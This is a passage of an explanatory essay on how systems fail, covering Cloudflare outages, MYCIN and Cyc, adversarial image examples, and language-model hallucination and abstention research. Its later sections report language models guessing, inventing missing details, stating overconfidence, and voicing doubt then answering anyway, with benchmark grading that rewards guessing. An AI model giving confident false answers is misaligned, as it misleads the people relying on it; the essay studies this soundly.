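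Some Cisco network switches did worse. Cisco (2026) listed models in its Catalyst 1200 and 1300 ranges and its CBS 250 and 350 ranges that rebooted after a fatal error in the process that handles DNS. According to iTnews' *Cloudflare DNS reply change crashed Cisco SME switches*, switches around the world restarted every 10 to 30 minutes. Restarting didn't help because the switch soon sent the same kind of DNS query and could receive the same kind of reply. Administrators stopped the reboots by turning off DNS lookups or the switch's requests for the time. A switch's main job is to pass traffic between computers, which doesn't require the time of day, so, as on Ariane 5, a failure in a minor function shut down a major one.

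Cloudflare had moved the change to its testing environment on 10 December, but it had no test for the order of aliases. The release to the rest of its network began late on 7 January (UTC) and had reached 90% of servers by 17:40 the next day. Cloudflare declared an incident at 18:19, began reversing the release at 18:27 and finished at 19:55. It doesn't intend to change the order again.

Either side could have prevented the failure by following Postel's rule. A conservative sender would have kept the order that other programs relied on, and a liberal receiver would have accepted both orders. The incident also shows that Thomson and Schinazi's argument applies to more than malformed messages. Servers had put aliases first for so long that clients came to depend on that order, whether or not the standard required it.

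### What the 1987 standard requires

The 1987 DNS standard describes an answer as "possibly preface by one or more CNAME RRs", which are alias records. This suggests that aliases come first, and Cloudflare originally wrote its software to put them first. But the sentence contains no "must", and engineers didn't standardise the use of such words in specifications until 1997. Elsewhere in the standard, the order of records within a set doesn't matter. A set contains records with the same name, type and class, so an alias and an address belong to different sets, and the standard doesn't clearly specify the order of sets.

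People had known about the danger for years. In 2002 the computer scientist Daniel Bernstein called an answer with the alias after the address a "bad packet", in a discussion of security bugs that such packets might trigger. In 2015 Joe Abley proposed a rule about the order, and Ray Bellis replied that the standard should instead forbid clients to depend on the order. Vixie (2015), a veteran DNS developer, pointed out that more than a billion installed clients would fail if the alias came last. Abley's proposal expired without becoming a standard.

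Six days after the incident, Abley and Neuteboom (2026) revived a proposal, *Ordering of RRSets in DNS Message Sections*, that would require servers to treat the answer as an ordered list and add each new set of records at the end. It would also allow clients to refuse answers built in any other way.

Engineers on the mailing list found this too broad. It could seem to forbid a server from mixing two types of address for the same name, which is harmless. In slides for a meeting in March, Abley and Neuteboom summarised the wording that list members preferred as "SHOULD emit in order; MUST accept any order". This again applies Postel's principle, but only to one specified variation instead of everything a receiver might be able to interpret.

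The slides described a revision like this as straightforward and included a request for the DNS working group to adopt the proposal. But Abley and Neuteboom kept the original rules in the version they published in August 2026, noting that they had only changed the version number while they waited for the group to have time. It was still an individual proposal, and it will expire on 7 February 2027 unless they renew it.

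The mailing list's wording seems better than the draft's. Many of the affected devices will never receive an update, so only the servers can protect them, by continuing to put aliases first. New clients can easily accept any order, as systemd-resolved already does. But once most clients do, a programmer who accidentally changes a server's order will see no failures in tests against current software. Server developers could then repeat Cloudflare's mistake unless they test the order directly or test against an old copy of glibc.

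## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, about seven weeks before Cloudflare's change to its DNS answers caused failures in other people's software, a file the company had generated for its own servers caused a much larger outage. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) cites Cloudflare's estimate that roughly 20% of websites use its services. Visitors had trouble reaching sites including X and OpenAI.

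The outage also allowed an unplanned comparison between stopping on an error and carrying on. Requests to customers' websites pass through a program called the core proxy, and Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of it to a new one. The same faulty file reached both versions, and the new one stopped with an error while the old one carried on.

### From a permission change to a worldwide failure

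The proxy gives each request a bot score, which estimates whether it came from a person or an automated program. A machine learning model computes most of the scores from "features", or traits of the request. Cloudflare rebuilds the file that lists these features every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains what went wrong:

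1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see the details of some underlying tables. They did this to improve security and reliability.
2. The query that builds the feature file asked for the columns of a table by name, without specifying which database the table was in. It now received the columns of the underlying tables too, so the file listed many features more than once.
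3. The file grew to more than 200 features. The model used only about 60, but the bot module reserves memory in advance and accepts at most 200.
4. Servers across the whole network received the file, and their bot modules failed to load it.

Prince writes that the number of rows more than doubled. If the file normally listed only the 60 or so features in use, it must have more than tripled to exceed the limit of 200. As with Ariane 5's horizontal velocity, engineers had relied on a margin that looked generous.

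### Errors from one proxy, zeros from the other

The new proxy crashed while handling requests, so visitors to sites that used the bot module saw an error page. The old proxy couldn't use the file either, but it kept passing requests along and gave each one a bot score of zero.

Real scores run from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person), and those below 30 mean that a request is at least likely to be automated. Zero means that the system hasn't evaluated the request, according to Cloudflare's customer guide, *Bot scores*. With every request scored zero, a site that blocks all scores below 30 would turn everyone away, while a site that blocks only scores of exactly 1 would let everyone in, including bots. The old proxy could therefore fail closed for one customer and open for another, depending on rules they had written to block bots rather than to handle failures.

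Prince confirms that customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use bot scores in their rules noticed nothing. The old proxy's failure therefore hurt fewer customers, so at 13:05 Cloudflare's engineers switched two services, a data store called Workers KV and a login service called Access, to an older version of the proxy. Errors fell even though the faulty file was still in circulation.

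The new proxy's failure was much easier to notice. Error pages show up in a server's statistics, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors. The old proxy didn't report any errors, so a site owner who saw thousands of blocked requests might well have concluded that they came from bots. If all customers had still been on the old proxy, the fault would have done less damage per hour but might have lasted many more hours.

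The comparison is limited because Cloudflare hadn't assigned customers to the two proxies at random, and Prince doesn't say how many visitors each one turned away.

### Two hours to find the cause

The failure was loud, so the engineers knew something was wrong, but they didn't know what was causing it. They were updating the database in stages, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part they had already updated. Every five minutes, the network could receive either a good file or a bad one. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) describes how the same test of a site might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

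Internal faults rarely come and go like this, so staff suspected a huge attack. Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although it runs on another company's equipment. This was a coincidence, but it made some of the team think an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems. Others tried to repair Workers KV, where the first symptoms had appeared, by limiting its traffic.

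The error message was little help because, as Prince quotes it, it showed only that the program had found an error where it needed a value, and contained nothing about the feature file or the limit of 200. Cloudflare's debugging tools also gathered extra information about each uncaught error, which used so much processor time that it slowed the network.

By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors at 11:28. The last services recovered at 17:06. (Prince's introduction gives 11:20 as the start, and a later Cloudflare post puts the whole failure at two hours and ten minutes.)

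### The argument over one line of Rust

Cloudflare wrote the new proxy in Rust, where a function that might fail returns either a value or an error, and the programmer has to decide what to do in each case. The shortest way to do this is to write `.unwrap()`, which takes the value if there is one and otherwise stops the program. The new proxy used `.unwrap()` with the feature file, and after Prince published the code, many programmers blamed that line for the outage.

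*Robust Software Isn’t About Error Handling*, a LessWrong post, argues that no error handler could have helped, because the file was already too long for the memory set aside by the time the program reached that line. (The post gives the limit as 20 instead of 200.) A handler could have logged the problem and failed anyway, returned a tidier error, or made more room and perhaps run out of memory somewhere else. The post concludes that programmers can't prevent every component from failing, so the whole system has to keep working when one does. It recommends trying new files on a small part of the network, isolating components and keeping an independently written version in reserve.

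One commenter, who has run large systems, replied that these measures fail too, because test environments always differ from the real one and an unused reserve system may have stopped working months before anyone needs it. The commenter wanted defences at every level, including software that behaves sensibly when a list is one item too long.

The commenter has the stronger argument, because the post leaves out a simple option. The program could have rejected the new file and kept using the previous one, which was only minutes old when the trouble began. Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identifies two places where programmers could have contained the error. The code that read the file could have fallen back on safe defaults, and the rest of the proxy could have let traffic through when the bot module failed. Cloudflare thinks customers would then probably have noticed nothing.

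The post is right, though, that a programmer can't make this choice by looking at one line. Keeping the old file requires a stored copy, a check before the new file replaces it, and the knowledge that slightly outdated bot detection does little harm. Brooker (2025), in *What Now?*, suggests three tests for whether a program should crash:

- *Are failures likely to happen on many machines at once?* At Cloudflare they were, because every server received the same file.
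- *Can a higher layer deal with them?* Replacing crashed servers, or restarting them as Erlang's supervisors do, wouldn't have helped while the replacements loaded the same file.
- *Can the program meaningfully continue?* The proxy could, with the last good file.

On all three counts, the proxy should have carried on. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), contrasts this with a database that keeps its copies up to date by sending them instructions such as "add 1 to x". A copy that skips an instruction it doesn't understand may be wrong from then on, so it shouldn't simply continue.

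Meyer (2025), in *CloudFlare outage*, asks where the contracts were, meaning explicit conditions that one part of a program must satisfy when it deals with another. The proxy already checked the number of features, so a contract there would not have detected anything new. A contract banning duplicate features would have been more useful in the program that built the file, where it could have stopped the error before it reached any server.

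Cloudflare now forbids `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts, and AI systems review its code for violations. Cloudflare claims that its new coding rules would have stopped both this outage and the one in December before the code went into use. That seems too strong, because the ban makes programmers choose a response to the error but doesn't ensure that they choose a good one. A programmer could obey it by writing code that returns an error for every request, and visitors would see the same error page.

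### Stale, open or closed

Cloudflare finished its repairs in spring 2026. If the database produced another unreadable feature file, the servers would now reject it and keep using the old one, which is called failing stale. If they had no old file, they would fail open, letting traffic through. For each of its other critical products, Cloudflare decided whether to fail open or closed by asking whether reduced service would be better than none.

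Failing stale can turn a visible fault into a silent one. If the servers had silently kept using the last good file in November, customers would have been happy, but bot operators would gradually have learned to evade detection. The servers therefore need to raise an alarm when they reject a file, and engineers need to limit how old the file in use can get. The Coder Cafe similarly advises that systems that fail open shouldn't hide a problem that could later become catastrophic.

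The right choice for a bot score is usually wrong for an access check, such as the one in Cloudflare Access, which confirms who people are before they can reach a company's internal applications:

| | Bot score | Access check |
|---|---|---|
| Fail stale | The site misses the newest bots. | People who are already logged in can continue, including anyone who has since lost permission. |
| Fail open | Every bot gets in for a while. | Strangers can reach the company's internal applications. |
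| Fail closed | The site turns real visitors away. | Employees can't log in, and their work may stop. |

Suppose a shop's website receives 700 requests a minute from people and 300 from bots. If it fails closed for three hours, it turns away 126,000 requests from people to stop 54,000 from bots, many of them harmless. Failing open is clearly better for the shop. For an internal application, even one intruder among a thousand employees may be too many, because nobody can undo the damage if the intruder copies the customer records.

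Access failed closed in November. Most people couldn't log in, but none of the failed attempts reached an application, and anyone already logged in could continue. This was inconvenient but seems to have been the right way for Access to fail. Secure Code Warrior also recommends failing closed when an error interrupts a financial transaction, by undoing the transaction completely, as in Gray's design.

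Other cases are less clear. A ticket seller might prefer to block everyone for ten minutes rather than let bots buy all the tickets to a concert. Web firewalls, which look for attacks in incoming requests, differ in their defaults. Check Point's *Setup Behavior Upon Failure* describes one that fails open unless the customer changes the setting. Cloudsoft, a consultancy, describes an AWS firewall that fails closed, and warns that an attacker who suspects that a site fails open may wait for an outage before attacking. It makes sense to let customers choose, as Cloudflare planned to do for some services.

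In November some customers made their systems fail open by changing their DNS records to send visitors directly to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first of these changes at about 11:48, and X switched at about 13:40. X became reachable again, but the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds because visitors there no longer connected to a nearby Cloudflare server. Security experts told Krebs on Security that customers who bypassed Cloudflare may have exposed themselves to attacks it normally blocks.

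Failing closed slowed the engineers making the repairs, because Cloudflare protects their tools with its own security products. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. An access check on repair tools should still fail closed, but authorised people need another secure way in. Cloudflare has since built backup routes to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026.

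### Releasing configuration gradually

Before the outage, Cloudflare released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, starting with those on free plans. If something went wrong, Cloudflare could automatically restore the previous version. It didn't apply this method to changes in configuration (the settings and data that control how the software behaves), which reached the whole network within seconds.

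Cloudflare called gradual release of configuration the most important part of its plan, and built a tool named Snapstone to do it. If a bad file goes to 1% of traffic and monitoring withdraws it after ten minutes, the total loss is the same as if the whole network had been down for six seconds. The disadvantage is that a file that takes half an hour to reach every server also takes that long to protect them all against a new kind of bot. That delay seems acceptable, and Cloudflare itself concedes that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary".

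However, a gradual release must cover every stage. In November, engineers updated the database gradually, but each bad file it produced still went everywhere at once. The gradual update made the fault harder to diagnose without making it much smaller. Another commenter on the LessWrong post noted that the system making the change received no reports of the failures, so nothing stopped the change. Monitoring must also cover the places where failures occur. Cloudflare released its January 2026 DNS change gradually too, but the failures occurred on other people's devices.

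### The outages of December and February

On 5 December 2025, before Cloudflare had finished these changes, another outage affected about 28% of its HTTP traffic for 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers against a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off with a "killswitch", a feature for quickly disabling a troublesome rule. The instruction to turn it off went to every server within seconds.

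Nobody had used the killswitch on this type of rule before. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read results that the skipped rule had never produced, and returned errors. The bug had been in the code for years. The new proxy kept working this time. In November, a different unexpected input had made the new proxy fail while the old one coped, so that outage alone doesn't show that the old proxy was more robust.

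Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) praises killswitches but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new kinds of failure. It also cautions against reading much into two outages so close together. If 12 independent accidents fall at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is only about 0.005%, so clusters are normal. The timing is therefore not a good reason to infer that Cloudflare was becoming less reliable, but the outages did have a common cause, since both began with a configuration change that reached the whole network without a gradual release.

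The repair work directly caused the next outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of Internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. Staff removed blocks by hand when customers asked. Because manual changes are risky, engineers wrote a program to remove the blocks automatically, and on 20 February 2026 it began deleting blocks that customers were still using.

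Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, trace this to a request for a list of the blocks awaiting deletion. The program included the label "pending_delete" but gave it no value. The server ignored the empty label and returned every customer's blocks, and the program started to delete them all. Neither program detected an error because the list was valid, even though it was the wrong one. A strict server would have rejected the incomplete request. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what happened when the program ran by itself, and its test data wasn't realistic enough to expose the mistake.

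The program worked through the list gradually, which limited the damage. It had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Many customers could restore their own service from Cloudflare's website, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings, and engineers didn't finish restoring those until 23:03. That was about five hours after the first withdrawals, although the post gives a total of six hours and seven minutes. Cloudflare now plans to stop changes automatically when they delete too much too quickly.

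## Systems that answer questions, from MYCIN to language models

Programs that answer people's questions often fail by giving a valid but wrong reply, as the server did in Cloudflare's February 2026 outage. A wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one, and the person who asked usually can't check it.

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. The specialists were rarely certain of their rules, so MYCIN attached a number to each conclusion to show how strongly the evidence supported it.

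### One inference in MYCIN

Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, calls these numbers certainty factors. They run from −1, when the evidence has disproved a conclusion, to 1, when the conclusion is certain. Zero means that there is no evidence or that it balances out. One of MYCIN's 200 original rules concerns a bacterium that is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), shaped like a rod and aerobic. Such a bacterium probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria, and the rule has a certainty factor of 0.8. Suppose the program has recorded "gram-negative" with certainty 1, "rod" with 0.8 and "aerobic" with 0.6:

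1. MYCIN gives the three conditions together the certainty of the weakest one, 0.6.
2. It multiplies this by the rule's own factor, 0.8, which gives 0.48.
3. Suppose a second rule supports the same conclusion with 0.5. MYCIN then closes half of the remaining gap to 1, which gives 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74.

MYCIN treats a value of 0.2 or less as unknown.

Certainty factors look like probabilities but don't combine like them. If the three conditions were independent, the probability that all of them held would be 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, not 0.6. Ten rules that each support a conclusion with a factor of 0.3 together bring it to 0.97, which is far too high if all ten depend on the same symptom. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas that combined them.

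In early versions of MYCIN, one piece of contrary evidence could cancel any amount of support. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later account of the project, gives an example in which eight or nine rules raised a hypothesis's certainty factor to 0.999. One opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 reduced it to 0.199, just below the cutoff, so MYCIN discarded the hypothesis. The developers changed the formula in about 1977, and the same evidence then gave 0.995.

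Even so, MYCIN's treatment advice was robust to errors in its certainty factors, at least for patients of the kind it was designed for. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the factors in the rules more and more coarsely. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1 (and the matching negative values), the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three. One drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could be wrong about the organism and still recommend the right drug.

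### The test against physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with physicians on the same ten cases. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked had chosen the cases from a county hospital's records because they were difficult to diagnose. MYCIN, five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

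Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. In every case where the organism responsible was treatable, MYCIN's drugs covered it, while the student's missed it in three.

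MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the result supports the claim that it was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. The raters also disagreed with each other. In one case, four would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice.

A more important limitation is that all ten patients had infectious meningitis, and a person had already picked out the relevant facts for the summary. Yu and colleagues therefore tested MYCIN only on the kind of patient it was designed for, and their results don't show what it would do with any other kind.

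### The patient with cholera

Five years later, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described such a patient in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (1984). He reported that if a physician told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before then. Cholera kills through diarrhoea, sometimes within hours, so the urgent treatment is to replace the lost fluid.

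MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but none for illness or death, so no rule could conclude that a patient would die before the treatment worked. The certainty factors did not reveal the problem either, because MYCIN treated a physician's answer as certain unless the physician said otherwise, and in this case the physician was right about the bacteria.

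MYCIN handled unfamiliar words better. If a physician typed an answer that wasn't in its vocabulary, it looked for a synonym and then for a spelling mistake. If it found neither, it reported that it didn't recognise the answer, displayed some acceptable ones and asked again. Legionnaires' disease was understood only after MYCIN was finished, and McCarthy notes that the program rejected the names of new bacteria. MYCIN thus alerted the physician when a word was missing from its vocabulary, but gave no warning when it recognised all the words and lacked the knowledge to use them safely.

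McCarthy called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually didn't recognise their own limitations. The second problem is hard to solve with certainty factors because they only compare hypotheses the program can already represent, so a program can handle uncertainty well inside its domain and still be unable to detect that a case lies outside it.

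MYCIN never went into routine use. Some experts told McCarthy that it could be sold to doctors if someone kept it up to date, while others considered it unusable except in experiments because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy thought it did reasonably well if its user had common sense, since a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. This safeguard depends on the physician, so a patient using the program alone wouldn't have it.

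### Cyc's millions of facts

In the same year, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to give computers the missing common sense. He thought expert systems failed at the edges of their domains because they had no general knowledge to fall back on, so his team set out to write that knowledge down in a formal language, one fact at a time. With facts such as "a person who loses too much fluid dies" and "medicine doesn't help the dead", a medical program could in principle work out what was wrong with MYCIN's advice about cholera.

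Everyday knowledge is full of contradictions, and in classical logic a single contradiction lets a program prove anything. Cyc's designers therefore divided its knowledge into "microtheories", each of which had to be consistent only within itself. One microtheory can state that vampires don't exist, while another, about the novel *Dracula*, states that they do.

Cyc grew to tens of millions of assertions over about four decades, and businesses used it for some specialised tasks. But most AI researchers now see it as a failed route to general common sense. Language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, handle everyday questions far better, although nobody wrote out the facts for them. Shortly before Lenat's death in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models were untrustworthy and would benefit from Cyc's explicit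 reasoning.

They had a point, because a person can inspect each step of an explicit argument, as a proof checker does. But adding facts only widens the range of questions a program can answer. The program still has to detect when a question falls outside that range, and having more facts doesn't ensure that it will.

### What learned models changed

MYCIN asked all the questions and accepted only single words or standard phrases in reply. A language model can interpret "pt has v bad diarhea since yest", and a current chatbot asked about cholera normally recommends fluids first. Learned models are much more robust than expert systems to noisy or unexpected wording, but they can be badly wrong with high confidence. The reasons are easiest to see in a model that classifies pictures.

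An image classifier might give each picture a score for "dog" and a score for "cat", then convert the two scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With the usual formula, scores of 5 and 1 give a 98% probability of a dog. If the picture shows a kettle, the model still has to divide 100% between dog and cat, and scores of 10 and 2 would give a 99.97% probability of a dog. That probability measures how much higher one label scored than the other, not whether the picture resembles anything in the training data. Distribution shift can therefore make a model's answer wrong without lowering the probability the model gives it.

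Small, deliberate changes can have the same effect. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. An image classifier had labeled the original a panda with 58% confidence, but it labeled the altered version a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Goodfellow's explanation is that many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of a picture's 150,000 numbers by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then adding the results. Someone who knows the weights can change every number by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5, which is enough to reverse almost any decision. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.03. The model is therefore far more robust to random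 noise than to an adversary's changes of the same size.

Language models can also fail on questions that seem trivial. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, and other models gave answers as high as 7. Language models process text in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues think distribution shift may have contributed to the errors, but DeepSeek-V3's limitations probably mattered more.

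### When to decline to answer

Unlike a rocket, a system that answers questions can nearly always say "I don't know" without causing immediate harm. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should similarly leave a character for a person to read.

Suppose a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and abstaining carries a penalty of *d*. If the system's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should answer when *p* is at least 1 − *d*.

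If the penalty for abstaining, *d*, is 0.1 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. At 95% confidence, answering has an expected penalty of 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for abstaining. At 85%, the expected penalty for answering is 0.15, so the system should abstain.

Suppose a system is asked 100 questions, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and 0.1 for each abstention. It is 99% confident about 60 of the questions, 92% confident about 20 and 50% confident about the other 20, and these confidence levels are accurate. If it answers everything, its expected penalty is 0.6 + 1.6 + 10 = 12.2. If it never answers, the penalty is 10. Under Chow's rule it abstains only on the last 20 questions, and the expected penalty falls to 0.6 + 1.6 + 2 = 4.2.

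### Where false answers come from

Many language models guess when they should abstain. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof connects producing statements with the apparently easier task of judging whether they are true.

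Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are falsehoods, picked at random from *E* possible falsehoods. Say that the model "accepts" a statement if it would produce it with a probability above 1/*E*, and otherwise "rejects" it. Let *u* be the share of true statements it rejects, and *s* the share of falsehoods it accepts. The two halves count equally, so the model's error rate on the test, *m*, is (*u* + *s*)/2. The argument then runs as follows:

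1. The model accepts *sE* falsehoods and produces each with a probability above 1/*E*. Together, these falsehoods make up at least a share *s* of what it produces.
2. The true statements that the model rejects make up a share *u* of the training text. If the model imitates the text well, rejected statements also make up about a share *u* of what it produces.
3. It produces each rejected statement with a probability of at most 1/*E*. If there are *V* true statements, the true ones can therefore account for at most *V*/*E* of that share. The rest, at least *u* − *V*/*E*, is false.
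4. Falsehoods therefore make up at least about *s* + *u* − *V*/*E* of what the model produces, which is 2*m* − *V*/*E*.

Each person has one true birthday and 364 possible false ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny. If a model misjudges 10% of the statements in the test, at least about 20% of the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

Birthdays are especially hard because they follow no pattern, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help predict one you haven't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once is a standard guide to how many never appear.

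*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that models that predict text well can be expected to hallucinate even under ideal conditions. The "must" in the title applies only to such models. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, but it imitates human writing very poorly. Developers can therefore reduce hallucinations after pretraining, when they train the model to be useful rather than just to imitate text.

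### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that this second stage often encourages guessing, because developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In Chow's terms, abstaining is penalized as much as being wrong, so *d* is 1 and the confidence needed to answer is zero. A student graded this way should answer every question. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used right-or-wrong grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit for uncertainty, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still rank below an answer that contained a hallucination.

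They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. With a probability *p* of being right, a model that answers can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns this into *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. The expected score for answering is therefore positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. This is Chow's rule again, with *t* equal to 1 − *d*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

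OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, illustrated the problem with two of its models in a post that accompanied the paper. The models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The last three rows below apply different penalties to the results:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers | 75% | 26% |
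| Abstentions | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Points with a penalty of 9 | −651 | −212 |

With ordinary grading, the older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. But even the more cautious model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered. With a penalty of 1 point or more, it would have scored higher if it had answered no questions.

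The incentive argument is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. The two OpenAI models differ in many ways besides how often they guess. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once under each grading scheme, and compare the results.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, questions that have no definite answer. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises, or concern things nobody knows or events after the model's training.

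The researchers assembled 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that can't be answered, and tested 20 models. They made some of the questions by removing information from ordinary mathematics and science problems. For example, "A baker makes 24 rolls and sells 9. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?", and a good response would point out that something is missing.

On one set of questions about things nobody knows, some models abstained almost perfectly, but on a set of medical questions with missing details, some almost never did. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Llama, a family of models from Meta, did about as well with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as with 405 billion.

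Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining, reducing abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training improves accuracy. Letting them reason for longer generally reduced abstention further. Some models invented the missing information, and some expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

These findings fit the incentive account. Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with known answers and reward correct ones, so the training provides little incentive to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model after each stage of its training, and the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention.

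Researchers disagree about why models fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty. They found that careful instructions made models abstain more often, but doubt that this solves the underlying problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes instead that reasoning models do register internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to act on it. The cases where a model expresses doubt and then answers anyway support the second view. If that view is right, better incentives could help a great deal, because training would only have to teach models to act on the doubt they already have.

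The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. Another language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and it agreed with human judges 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The effect of reasoning training is more informative, because AbstentionBench compared reasoning models with the versions they were made from.

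### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule requires accurate confidence, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. One reason is that developers train them on people's ratings of their responses, which can reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct.

In the example with 100 questions, suppose the system reports 95% confidence on the last 20 but still gets only half of them right. Under the same rule, it now answers all 100, so the rule no longer prevents any errors and the expected loss rises from 4.2 back to 12.2.

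Developers can correct overconfidence by comparing a model's stated confidence with its results on a set of test questions, but the correction may not hold for other kinds of question. Suppose that when a medical model reports 92% confidence, it is right 92% of the time about adults but only 60% of the time about children. If its developers tested it only on adults, it will have a version of MYCIN's problem with cholera and keep answering questions about children, at an expected penalty of 0.4 each instead of the 0.1 for abstaining.

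Another way to detect ignorance is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, which is good evidence that it didn't know the right one. When it counted the Ds in its own name, it sometimes answered 2 and sometimes 3, which was also a warning. A majority vote would still have been wrong, because it never gave the correct answer, 1. But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time.

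Kalai and colleagues also cite several studies in which access to a search engine or a collection of documents reduced hallucinations. But if the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.
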